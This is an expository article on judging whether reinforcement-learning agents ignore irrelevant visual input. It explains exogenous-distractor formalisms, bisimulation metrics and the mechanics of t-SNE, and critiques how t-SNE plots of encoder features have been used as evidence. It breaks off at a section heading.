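# Using t-SNE plots of encoder features to judge whether a reinforcement-learning agent ignores irrelevant input

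## What does it mean for an agent to ignore irrelevant input?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At every time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. The rewards from one run, or episode, add up to the return, and training changes the agent to increase its expected return. The observation is often a camera image, and much of the image may be irrelevant to the task, such as clouds over a motorway or people walking behind a robot. Researchers have built many agents that are meant to ignore such input. As evidence of success, they often present a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture of vectors from inside the agent's network, and interpret tight clusters of points as a sign that the agent ignores the background.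 What such a plot could show depends on what "ignores" means, and people use the word in at least three different ways.

### A walker in front of a video

A standard test case is the walker from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of simulated bodies with tasks attached. The walker is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Its state is 18 numbers giving positions and velocities, and the agent sets six controls. In the walking task, the reward combines terms for an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000.

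Now suppose the agent sees the walker only through a camera, and someone has replaced the plain backdrop with a video of traffic. The agent's network has two parts. The encoder turns the image into a vector of numbers called features. The policy head turns the features into an action, or more exactly into a probability for each possible action. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, write this as $a = \pi(f(o))$, where $o$ is the observation, $f$ the encoder, $\pi$ the policy head and $a$ the action. In the experiments of Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, one observation is a stack of three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, because a single still image does not show how fast anything is moving. The stack contains 63,504 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 50 for most of their agents.

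### The state as a pair

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, gave the split between relevant and irrelevant its usual mathematical form, the exogenous block Markov decision process. Their illustration is an agent walking through a park beside a pond. Its position on the path is one part of the world; the ducks, the ripples and the changing light are the other. The full state of the environment, which the agent never sees directly, is accordingly a pair $(s, \xi)$, and the two halves evolve separately:

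$$p(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(\xi' \mid \xi), \qquad \text{reward} = R(s, a).$$

For the walker, $s$ is the task-relevant state, which includes the joint angles and velocities. Its next value depends on its current value and the action $a$, not on the traffic video in the background. That video is the distractor $\xi$, and it plays on whatever the walker does. The reward does not depend on $\xi$. *DMC-VB* (2024), a dataset built on the same simulated bodies, includes the camera viewpoint and the agent's colour as part of $\xi$, along with the background.

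The camera turns the pair into an observation $x$. The word "block" in the name refers to the assumption that no two different pairs ever produce the same observation. In principle, one can therefore recover both $s$ and $\xi$ from the image, and there exists an ideal encoder $\phi^*$ with $\phi^*(x) = s$, which returns the task-relevant state and drops the rest. Luo and colleagues turn this into a standard for real encoders. An encoder must give two observations the same features if they share the same $s$, and different features if they don't. The second condition is needed because an encoder that outputs zero for every image would meet the first and be useless.

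The formalism is still in use, and *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) builds on it. But the line between $s$ and $\xi$ is not always as clear as in the traffic video. None of the reward terms depends on the walker's horizontal position on a flat floor, but the walker's movements change that position, so it cannot belong to a $\xi$ that evolves on its own. Some environments can also be split in several valid ways, and the method in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) looks for the split with the fewest possible values of $s$. *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) uses a looser definition. It adds 40 distractor variables to control tasks, 20 of which are fixed linear functions of the agent's action. These 20 break the strict rule $p(\xi' \mid \xi)$, but they affect neither the reward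 nor the relevant state, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring them.

### Features, actions and return

Let $x$ and $x_+$ be two observations that share $s$ and differ in $\xi$. For example, both might show the walker in the same pose and motion, one in front of traffic and the other in front of a beach. Someone who says the agent ignores the background may mean any of the following.

- Feature invariance: the encoder $\phi$ gives both observations the same vector, $\phi(x) = \phi(x_+)$.
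- Behavioural invariance: the agent chooses the same actions with the same probabilities, $\pi(a \mid x) = \pi(a \mid x_+)$ for every $a$. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) uses the term "endogenous policy" for a policy that is not a function of the distractor.
- Unchanged return: the expected return is the same whatever plays behind the walker.

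Feature invariance implies behavioural invariance if the policy head reads only the features, because identical features then produce identical action probabilities. This argument requires the features to be exactly equal. If they are merely close, the definitions still allow the policy head to turn a small difference in features into a large difference in action probabilities.

Behavioural invariance in turn implies unchanged return. If the action depends on $s$ alone, the probability that the walker passes through a given sequence of states and actions is

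$$p(s_0)\,\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and $\xi$ appears nowhere in it. The rewards depend only on those states and actions, so the expected return cannot depend on $\xi$ either. Single episodes will still vary by chance.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose that 48 of the 50 features describe the walker and the last two track the brightness of the backdrop, but the policy head has zero weights on those two. The features then change with every cut in the video while the actions stay the same. An optimal policy can also depend on the distractor. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which two different actions are equally good in the same state. An agent can then take one in front of traffic and the other in front of the beach, and earn the highest possible return both times. A walker that leads with a different leg depending on the scenery, without losing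 speed, would be an agent of this kind.

An agent can also have any of these properties without being competent. If a walker falls over immediately whatever video is playing behind it, its return is unchanged across videos, and quite possibly its behaviour is invariant too.

### Which distractors?

Each definition also leaves open which set of backgrounds the features, actions or return must stay the same across. An agent might ignore every video it saw in training but make mistakes on a new one. Invariance to held-out distractors, which the agent never saw in training, is the stronger and more useful property. Luo and colleagues test with both training and held-out backgrounds, using ten-second clips of driving, 817 for training and 90 held out for testing.

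Distractors also differ in how they behave over time. The simplest is noise drawn afresh for each frame, like the snow on an untuned television. A photograph behind the walker is the opposite extreme, because it does not change during the episode. A video lies in between, and Luo and colleagues model it by letting $\xi$ be the frame number, which increases by one at each step and resets when the clip ends. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a corresponding distinction in its theory. The plain block model allows only noise that is independent from one moment to the next, while the exogenous version also allows noise that persists.

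The difference matters for training because many methods train the encoder to predict what comes next. Keeping a video in the features helps with this prediction because the video is quite predictable, while keeping fresh noise doesn't help because it is unpredictable. Efroni and colleagues explain that, in the park example, a model that learns to tell real transitions from fake ones can use the ducks to do it, and may end up with a separate internal state for every combination of path position and duck position. An agent that copes with per-frame noise may therefore still fail to cope with a video.

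Blur and glare differ from distractors. *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Grooten, Sokar et al., 2023) contrasts a traffic sign hidden from a car's camera by sun glare with a bright billboard in Times Square. The billboard is a distractor in the sense used here, but the glare hides part of $s$ itself, and no encoder can restore information that never reached the camera.

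The original DeepMind Control tasks cannot test whether an agent ignores irrelevant input, because their camera, lighting and background stay constant and every change in the image comes from a change in the task-relevant state. Two papers add video as a distractor. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) puts driving videos behind Atari games and under simulated robots, but draws the training and test videos from the same pool of 840. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) adds natural video to DeepMind Control tasks, including those with the walker. In both cases, the agent can train with the distractor present.

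Hansen and Wang reversed this in their DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB). The agent trains in one fixed, clean environment and is tested with random colours and video backgrounds, all held out from training. The benchmark was still a standard choice in July 2026, when *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) used it. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) offers the widest range of distractors. It can change object colour, camera position and background video, separately or together, and the strength of each change is adjustable. In the static version, a distractor stays fixed for the whole episode, while in the dynamic version it changes smoothly from frame to frame. The suite has up to 60 videos for training and another 30 for testing on unseen backgrounds.

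A good score with familiar videos is evidence only that the agent can ignore those videos. DMControl-GB tests whether the agent can ignore visual changes it has never seen, and methods for it usually rely on artificially altered training images.

### The bisimulation metric

Several of the methods whose plots appear in this literature train the encoder towards a particular target, the bisimulation metric. This is a distance between states that takes no account of what they look like. Two states are close if they pay similar rewards now and lead to similar futures, whichever action the agent takes. As a formula,

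$$d(x_1, x_2) = \max_a \Big( |R(x_1,a) - R(x_2,a)| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,a),\, P(\cdot \mid x_2,a);\, d\big) \Big).$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. $P(\cdot \mid x,a)$ is the distribution over next observations after action $a$, and $W$ is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, which is the least average distance, measured by $d$, that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later differences count for less. Since $d$ appears on both sides, we compute it by starting with $d = 0$ everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

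The distance is appealing to anyone worried about backgrounds because it is exactly zero between two observations with the same $s$. Luo and colleagues prove this by following the repeated calculation, which starts with all distances at zero. In each round, the reward term is zero because rewards depend only on $s$ and $a$. The future term is also zero, because one can pair the possible next observations so that both members of each pair share the same next $s$, and the previous round gave such pairs distance zero. The distance therefore doesn't depend on whether the background shows traffic or a beach. It doesn't depend on the walker's horizontal position either, which suits the task because the same actions earn the same rewards a metre further along the same flat floor.

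Zhang and colleagues used the bisimulation metric in their 2020 method, deep bisimulation for control. The method takes pairs of observations from the agent's experience and trains the encoder so that the distance between their feature vectors approaches the reward difference plus the discounted distance between the predicted next features. If training matched this target exactly, distances between features would equal bisimulation distances.

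In practice they replace the maximum over all actions, which takes too much computation, with the actions the agent actually takes. This weakens the guarantee. Luo and colleagues show that this policy-dependent version still gives distance zero for equal $s$ if the policy is already behaviourally invariant. But if the policy picks different, equally good actions in front of different backgrounds, and those actions earn reward at different times, the distance can be above zero, even for an optimal policy. Efroni and colleagues note that where the reward is the same everywhere, all states have distance zero and the metric merges them. In a task that gives no reward until the goal, the metric therefore doesn't help an encoder trained on early experience distinguish the body's poses.

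### Why look at the features at all?

A walker can earn a high return in front of any video for very different reasons, so measuring the return doesn't show how it succeeds. In their 2018 work on natural video, Zhang and colleagues found that policies for their simulated robots were open-loop, meaning the agents produced a sequence of movements without using the image. Such a policy ignores the robot in the image as well as the background. Zhang and colleagues left these robot tasks out of the benchmark they proposed.

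Similarly, *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes how agents in Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, can learn to place their paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball closely. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent that easily beat its opponent in the normal game could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. The opponent's paddle affects play, so it is not strictly a distractor, but the score did not show how much the agent relied on it.

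A third Pong experiment is closer to the example of the walker and its video. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made the game deterministic, added irrelevant pictures and a frame counter to the screen, and gave different agents different parts of the screen. All of them came very close to the best possible return in training, including one set up to rely on the frame counter. In the video model above, $\xi$ is also a frame counter. When every game begins the same way, an agent can do very well by attending only to this distractor and using the count to replay a memorised sequence of moves.

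The problem persists in newer agents. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that tool-using agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn to pick a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, whether or not the task needs it. Adding a reward for necessary tool use removed this behavior without reducing task performance.

Testing on held-out distractors catches some of these cases, because a policy that depends on the old background may fail with a new one. But a drop in return doesn't show whether the encoder let background information through or the policy head reacted badly to a slight change. A high return is also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues criticize earlier work for judging bisimulation-style methods mainly by return, which left the source of the gains unclear. It makes sense to examine the features, because the policy head gets all its information about the video from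 them. But each feature vector contains about 50 numbers, so nobody can tell just by looking at thousands of them whether they group by pose or by background.

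## How does t-SNE turn encoder features into a picture?

Suppose a researcher records 1,000 frames of the walker and runs each one through the encoder, producing 1,000 feature vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of 50 numbers each. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), maps each vector $z_i$ to a point $y_i$ in the plane, so that close neighbours in the 50-dimensional space mostly remain neighbours. It uses only the distances between vectors, not the images, rewards or actions. Researchers use labels such as the walker's pose only to colour the points afterwards.

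### Neighbour weights

The first step turns distances into weights. For each frame $i$, the algorithm centres a bell curve on $z_i$ and gives every other frame $j$ a share of the total weight:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\!\big(-\lVert z_i - z_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}, \qquad p_{i|i} = 0.$$

The weights in row $i$ sum to 1, so we can read $p_{j|i}$ as the probability of picking frame $j$ as a random neighbour of frame $i$. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ is the width of the bell curve. A small bandwidth puts nearly all the weight on the nearest frame, while a very large one gives all frames about the same weight.

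Nobody sets the bandwidths by hand. The user picks a single number for the whole plot, the perplexity, which is defined for each row as

$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the row in bits. If a row spreads all its weight equally over $k$ frames, its perplexity is exactly $k$, so perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. Perplexity rises with the bandwidth, so the algorithm can find each $\sigma_i$ by binary search, halving the interval according to whether the perplexity is too high or too low. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, note that each point has only one best-fitting bandwidth and that the perplexity can be anything from 1 to $n-1$.

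### A worked example

In a simple example, five frames have one feature each, so they lie on a line: A at 0, B at 1, C at 3, D at 10 and E at 20. The frames are dense around A and sparse around E. The perplexity is 2.

The squared distances from A to the others are 1, 9, 100 and 400. A bandwidth of 1 gives a perplexity of 1.09, which is too low, and a bandwidth of 5 gives 2.45, which is too high. Halfway between, $\sigma_A = 3$ gives 1.98. That is still slightly low, so the search moves up to 4, which gives 2.19, and then narrows in on $\sigma_A = 3.10$. At this bandwidth $2\sigma_A^2 = 19.2$, and the four exponentials are

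$$e^{-1/19.2} = 0.949, \quad e^{-9/19.2} = 0.626, \quad e^{-100/19.2} = 0.0055, \quad e^{-400/19.2} \approx 10^{-9}.$$

They add up to 1.581, and dividing each by this sum gives the row for A. For E, whose squared distances are 100 to D, 289 to C, 361 to B and 400 to A, the same procedure gives a bandwidth of 6.92.

| Row | Bandwidth | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dense) | 3.10 | – | 0.600 | 0.396 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
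| E (sparse) | 6.92 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.802 | – |

E's bandwidth is more than twice A's because E's neighbours are further away. If E used A's bandwidth, D would get more than 99.9% of the weight, leaving E with effectively one neighbour. A's perplexity would be 2.86 if it used E's bandwidth. The bandwidth search removes these differences, along with much of the information about how dense each neighbourhood was.

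Next, the algorithm averages the two directions to get one affinity per pair:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

A has a weight of 0.559 in B's row, so the affinity between A and B is $(0.600 + 0.559)/10 = 0.116$. E has a weight of only 0.040 in D's row, because C is closer to D than E is, and the affinity between D and E is $(0.802 + 0.040)/10 = 0.084$. D and E are ten times as far apart as A and B, yet their affinity is nearly three quarters as large.

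The averaging ensures that outliers affect the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton explain that with a single bell curve for all pairs, a far-off point would have tiny affinities with every other point, so its place on the map would hardly affect the result. With averaging, each point's affinities add up to more than $1/(2n)$, so every point has some influence.

### Laying out the map

The map needs affinities of its own. t-SNE computes them from the positions $y_i$ with a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

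$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

t-SNE switches curves because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. A map that shows small distances accurately therefore has to put moderately distant points much too far out. The method's predecessor, SNE, used a bell curve for both the features and the map, and the many weak attractions from such points pulled everything into the middle and closed the gaps between clusters.

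The t-distribution falls off more slowly than SNE's bell curve. The similarity of two map points drops to a tenth of its maximum when they are 1.5 units apart under the bell curve and 3 units apart under the t-distribution. It drops to a hundredth at 2.1 and 9.9 units, respectively. Pairs that are only moderately dissimilar therefore end up far apart on the map, which is one source of the wide white gaps in t-SNE plots.

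The algorithm then looks for positions that make the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

It starts from an initial layout, in the original version a tiny random cloud around the origin, and repeatedly moves each point downhill on $C$. The gradient for point $i$ is

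$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})\,(y_i - y_j)\,(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1},$$

and one step of the descent is

$$y_i^{(t)} = y_i^{(t-1)} - \eta \frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} + \alpha(t)\big(y_i^{(t-1)} - y_i^{(t-2)}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the last term is momentum, a fraction of the previous move. (The 2008 paper prints a plus sign in front of $\eta$, but going downhill requires a minus.) As *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) explains, the gradient splits into attractive and repulsive forces. Two points whose affinity in feature space exceeds their affinity on the map move towards each other, and in the opposite case they move apart.

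During the first part of the run, the algorithm multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, then returned it to 1. Because the $q_{ij}$ must still add up to 1, nearly all of them are too small to match the exaggerated $p_{ij}$, and the descent concentrates on the largest affinities. Groups contract into tight, widely separated clumps, which leaves room for whole clumps to move past one another into a better overall arrangement.

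### What follows from the definition

Near neighbours contribute most to $C$, so it rises far more when the map separates them than when it places dissimilar points together. Suppose a pair has an affinity of 0.1 in feature space, but the map puts the two points so far apart that $q_{ij} = 0.001$. This pair adds $0.1 \times \ln 100 = 0.46$ to $C$. In the reverse error, a pair with affinity 0.001 lands so close together that $q_{ij} = 0.1$, and it contributes $-0.005$. This second error raises $C$ only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ sum to 1 and the excess affinity given to this pair leaves less for the others.

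t-SNE preserves even near neighbours only in part. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods on four datasets from genetics, cell biology and text, measuring how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours remain among its ten nearest on the map. t-SNE kept the most on every dataset, with averages between 20% and 46%. But on all four, its map distances tracked the original distances less well than those of principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. The datasets had between 3,450 and 485,900 points, and a plot of a few hundred frames may keep a larger share of its neighbours.

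The distances between clusters and the sizes of clusters carry little information. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) lists both among the known pitfalls of t-SNE, along with clusters that appear in random data. Sizes are unreliable because t-SNE gives each point its own bandwidth, as in the five-point example. A group of frames with nearly identical features can therefore cover as much of the map as a group with quite different features.

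t-SNE also discards the overall scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 100 multiplies every bandwidth by 100, so all the $p_{ij}$ stay the same. An encoder whose features barely differ between frames can therefore produce exactly the same plot as one whose features differ a hundred times as much. Bergam and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the squared distances also leaves the set of possible maps unchanged.

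The map affinities $q_{ij}$ depend only on distances between map points, so they stay the same if the whole map is rotated, mirrored or shifted, and directions such as "left" and "up" have no meaning. The cost function also has many local minima, so two runs from different random starts can end in different arrangements. Two plots fitted separately, such as one for each of two agents, therefore have no common scale or orientation. If the clusters in one plot look half as wide as those in the other, we can't infer from this which encoder's features are closer together.

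### From the network to the plot

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, handle these limits well. Their agent learns to navigate mazes, and its network turns a maze position and a time horizon into a vector. They plot the vectors for a maze's cells at several horizons, fitting t-SNE separately for each panel. Because t-SNE leaves the orientation arbitrary, they rotate and reflect each panel to match the floor plan as closely as possible. Each cell keeps the same colour across panels. For their three-dimensional versions, they report a perplexity of 30, PCA initialisation and random seed 0, and they warn that "projection coordinates are not physical distances".

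Kong and colleagues measure distances between the full vectors rather than between points in the plot. In one of the mazes, at the shortest horizon, the rank correlation between vector distance and walking distance was 0.95 for cells at most eight steps apart, and −0.01 for cells further apart. At a horizon of 256 steps, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.97. Long distances in the shortest-horizon panel therefore tell readers nothing about walking distance, but they would need the table to see this.

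Anyone making a t-SNE plot for an agent with a distractor must first choose which vector to plot. In a simple agent, it is the encoder's output, which goes straight to the policy head. Other designs have several candidates. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, a two-headed layer splits the encoder's output into a task-relevant and a task-irrelevant vector, and only the task-relevant one reaches the policy. A plot of the encoder's output could therefore show background that the policy never receives. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the policy reads a latent state together with a running summary of earlier latent states and actions, so a plot of the latent state alone would leave out part of the policy's input.

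The number of points to plot now depends mostly on legibility, and it matters less than the choice of frames. The original algorithm became impractical much beyond 10,000 points, but current implementations can handle tens of millions. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) plots 10,000 evenly spaced states of a simple simulated environment. It also includes a panel for the encoder before training. This comparison is easy to add and useful, because any structure in that panel cannot be the result of learning. A point can also summarise a whole episode instead of a single frame, as in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), where an agent has to work with unfamiliar partners.

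Many people run PCA first and pass only the leading components to t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions this way to save time and suppress some noise. That makes sense for images with hundreds or thousands of pixels. For 50 features, it saves little time and risks losing information, since PCA discards the directions with the least variance. If the encoder stores the brightness of the backdrop in two features that vary only slightly, PCA may remove them before t-SNE starts, even though the policy head can still use them. De Bodt and colleagues also warn that this step can affect the result, especially when it discards a large share of the variance.

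Van der Maaten and Hinton give a typical perplexity range of 5 to 50 and used 40. Recent reinforcement-learning papers stay within that range. *How smoothing the affinity matrix affects neighborhood preservation in t-SNE* (2026) tested values from 30 to 200 on images of handwritten digits and found that higher perplexity made the map worse at keeping each point's ten nearest neighbours. The number of frames per group also matters. If each pose of the walker appears in only ten frames, then at a perplexity of 30 every point must put some weight on frames with other poses, however well the encoder separates them. De Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several perplexity values, reporting the range, and leaving technical settings such as those of the optimiser at their defaults.

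Initialisation used to be random, so the layout depended on the seed. Current software often starts from the first principal components, which makes the layout more reproducible. The openTSNE package, which de Bodt and colleagues used, does this by default and uses a default perplexity of 30.

When a plot compares two conditions, t-SNE can fit them together or separately. *RoboFFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies, compares a policy's actions before and after fine-tuning. It fits up to 2,500 short action sequences from each version together, then splits the points into two panels that share one coordinate system. This works because both sets of vectors are actions in the same units. It would also work for one encoder's features on two different backgrounds. It doesn't work for two encoders trained separately, because the seventh feature of one doesn't correspond to the seventh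 feature of the other, so distances between their vectors are meaningless. Plots that compare agents therefore nearly always use separate fits.

The points on a t-SNE map can be coloured by joint angle, estimated value or background video. The same map can look well organised under one colouring and random under another, so it is worth showing more than one. de Bodt and colleagues recommend drawing the points in random order so that one group doesn't hide another. They also recommend using the same scale on both axes and leaving out tick marks and axis labels, which suggest that distances on the map can be measured. If an argument relies heavily on a plot, they ask for a quality measure, such as the share of nearest neighbours the plot preserves, along with the software version and all settings.

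### UMAP

Some newer papers instead use UMAP, a 2018 method that builds on a faster variant of t-SNE. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, then arranges the points on a plane so that linked points attract each other and all points repel each other. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in its stronger attraction, which produces more compact and more sharply separated clusters from the same data. On their four datasets, UMAP kept 8% to 25% of the ten nearest neighbours, less than t-SNE each time. The warnings about distances between clusters apply equally to UMAP, and if a cluster is tighter in a UMAP plot than in a t-SNE plot, the difference may be due only to the choice of method. Freed and colleagues use UMAP to examine an agent trained on the Distracting Control Suite, and support the plots with tests of nearest neighbours in the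 latent space itself.

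## What do plots of ordinary episodes show?

The easiest way to get frames for a t-SNE plot is to run the trained agent and record its observations, but this doesn't control which poses appear against which backgrounds. The early plots use such frames, though some later papers swap the background on purpose.

### Maps of Atari games

The practice goes back to the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent from 2015 that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN estimates the return it can expect from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It computes these estimates from the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, which we can treat as its features. DQN's developers made a t-SNE map of this layer for Space Invaders, using frames from two hours of the agent's play and 30 minutes of a human's. The two sets of points overlapped and had similar structure,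 so the developers concluded that the features generalise to play that the agent didn't produce. Space Invaders has no background video, and the developers didn't claim that DQN would ignore one.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) turned such maps into a method for finding out what a DQN does. They recorded 120,000 game states per map, reduced the 512 features to 50 with PCA and then ran t-SNE. They coloured the points by estimated value, by time, or by facts they extracted from the game by hand, such as the ball's position. Clicking on a point showed the corresponding frame, and they did the rest of the analysis manually.

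In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster contained frames in which a bug let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these frames the same high values as frames with a finished tunnel, which they took as a sign that the network represents the dynamics of the game as well as the pixels. Colouring the map by time showed that the agent struggled when only a few bricks remained. It kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern and hit no bricks.

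These are descriptions of what the network groups together, and anyone can check them against the frames. Zahavy and colleagues also concluded that this grouping explains DQN's success, but they didn't claim that the network ignores anything. They found evidence that it fails to ignore the score display. The evidence came from saliency maps, which show how strongly the value estimate responds to a small change in each pixel. In Breakout, a second wall of bricks appears after the first, and only the score distinguishes the two screens. The best agents of the time scored around 450 points, roughly the value of one wall, out of a possible 896. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the network relied too heavily on the score pixels, and suggested training an agent without them.

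Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, object that Atari scenes are too uniform for this kind of analysis. Two Breakout frames that mean the same thing for the player also have nearly the same pixels. A cluster of tunnel frames may therefore show only that the images are similar, not that the agent understands what a tunnel is for. They also criticise the manual labelling and the instability of t-SNE layouts.

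Their alternative test bed is Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels, so frames with the same meaning can look quite different. They collected nearly 25,000 frames from one of these games, CoinRun. On the t-SNE map of an ordinary agent, the features spread out without forming clear clusters. They then trained an agent with an extra module that maps its features to two dimensions and sorts them into clusters during training. Halving the number of frames or changing the random seed drastically changed the t-SNE layout of this agent's features, but the module's own map stayed the same.

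The module's clusters seem meaningful. In three games, 15 human evaluators watched clips from each cluster and mostly agreed with statements that the clusters were interpretable. But Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal explain that the training loss pulls the features within a cluster closer together. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents trained without the module.

The objection that an encoder may simply group similar images is much weaker when a video plays behind the agent. Two frames of the walker in the same pose, one in front of traffic and one in front of a beach, differ in most of their pixels. If an encoder places them side by side, raw image similarity is a poor explanation. This makes plots with distractors more interesting than the Atari maps, and probably helps explain why people began to read more into them.

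### Linked pairs and predicted values

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues used t-SNE to support the claim that an encoder trained with deep bisimulation for control (DBC) ignores the background. They made one map from the DBC encoder's features and another from those of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image so that a second network can reconstruct it. Each point's colour shows the value the agent predicts for that state, from purple (low) to yellow (high). Lines connect some points to their images, which come in pairs showing the robot in a similar configuration against different backgrounds.

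On the DBC map, the two members of a pair are neighbours. On the VAE map, the same pairs are far apart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their encoder "learns to ignore irrelevant information" and places similar robot poses close together, however much the backgrounds differ. (The paper also has a theorem linking bisimulation clusters to the causes of reward, but that concerns exact clusters in theory, not groups of points on a map.)

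A second map comes from a driving task in CARLA, a road simulator, where the agent sees a 300-degree view from five cameras. One part of the map contains frames with an obstacle on the right, whether a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. Another contains frames in which the agent's car has flipped onto its side, with walls that look different in the setting sun. A third contains frames of clear road under various skies. The map shows the encoder after 10,000 training steps, whereas the driving results in the table come from agents trained for 100,000.

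The caption doesn't say how the linked pairs were chosen, which greatly affects how much they prove. Suppose that only 5% of all pairs with matching poses end up as neighbours on the map. If we drew three pairs at random, the chance that all three would be neighbours is $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000, so seeing three such pairs would be strong evidence against the 5% figure. But someone who looked through 100 pairs for good examples would expect to find five. Even if the pairs were chosen at random, three are too few to show that nearly all pairs are close. If half of all pairs were close, three random draws would still all be neighbours one time in eight.

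Selection can also distort the comparison with the other encoder. If a researcher picks pairs because they are close on map A, those pairs will tend to be further apart on map B, even if both encoders are equally good. This is because each map misplaces some pairs, and the selection excludes map A's errors but not map B's. In a fair comparison, the researcher would choose pairs by pose and background before looking at either map.

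The VAE is also a weak baseline. To rebuild the image, it has to store the background, which covers most of the frame. Its t-SNE plot illustrates what happens when an encoder is trained to keep everything, but it is weak evidence that the bisimulation loss removed the background in DBC. An encoder trained on reward alone, for example, might also have kept less of the background than the VAE.

The colours also need careful interpretation. DBC trains its encoder partly on the error in the value estimate, so the encoder learns to arrange features in a way that makes value easy to predict. The bisimulation loss has a similar effect because it separates states with different rewards. A smooth progression from purple to yellow is therefore expected if training worked at all, and it could appear even if the agent seriously failed to ignore the background. For example, an agent might wrongly expect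 a return of 300 whenever it sees traffic and 600 whenever it sees a beach. Its frames could then form one purple group and one yellow group, and the plot would look orderly even though the background had produced both the groups and the colours.

Zhang and colleagues report a better check in their appendix. They took ten nearby points from the t-SNE map and averaged the ten images. The robot came out crisp and the background blurry, so the ten frames showed the same pose against different video backgrounds. Choosing frames by their position on the map left less room for picking convenient examples. The blur also makes it unlikely that the frames were consecutive moments of one episode. But the check covers only one spot on the map, and they don't show the same average for the VAE. Repeating it at a hundred random spots for both encoders would have taken little work and been considerably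 more convincing.

### Colouring by reward

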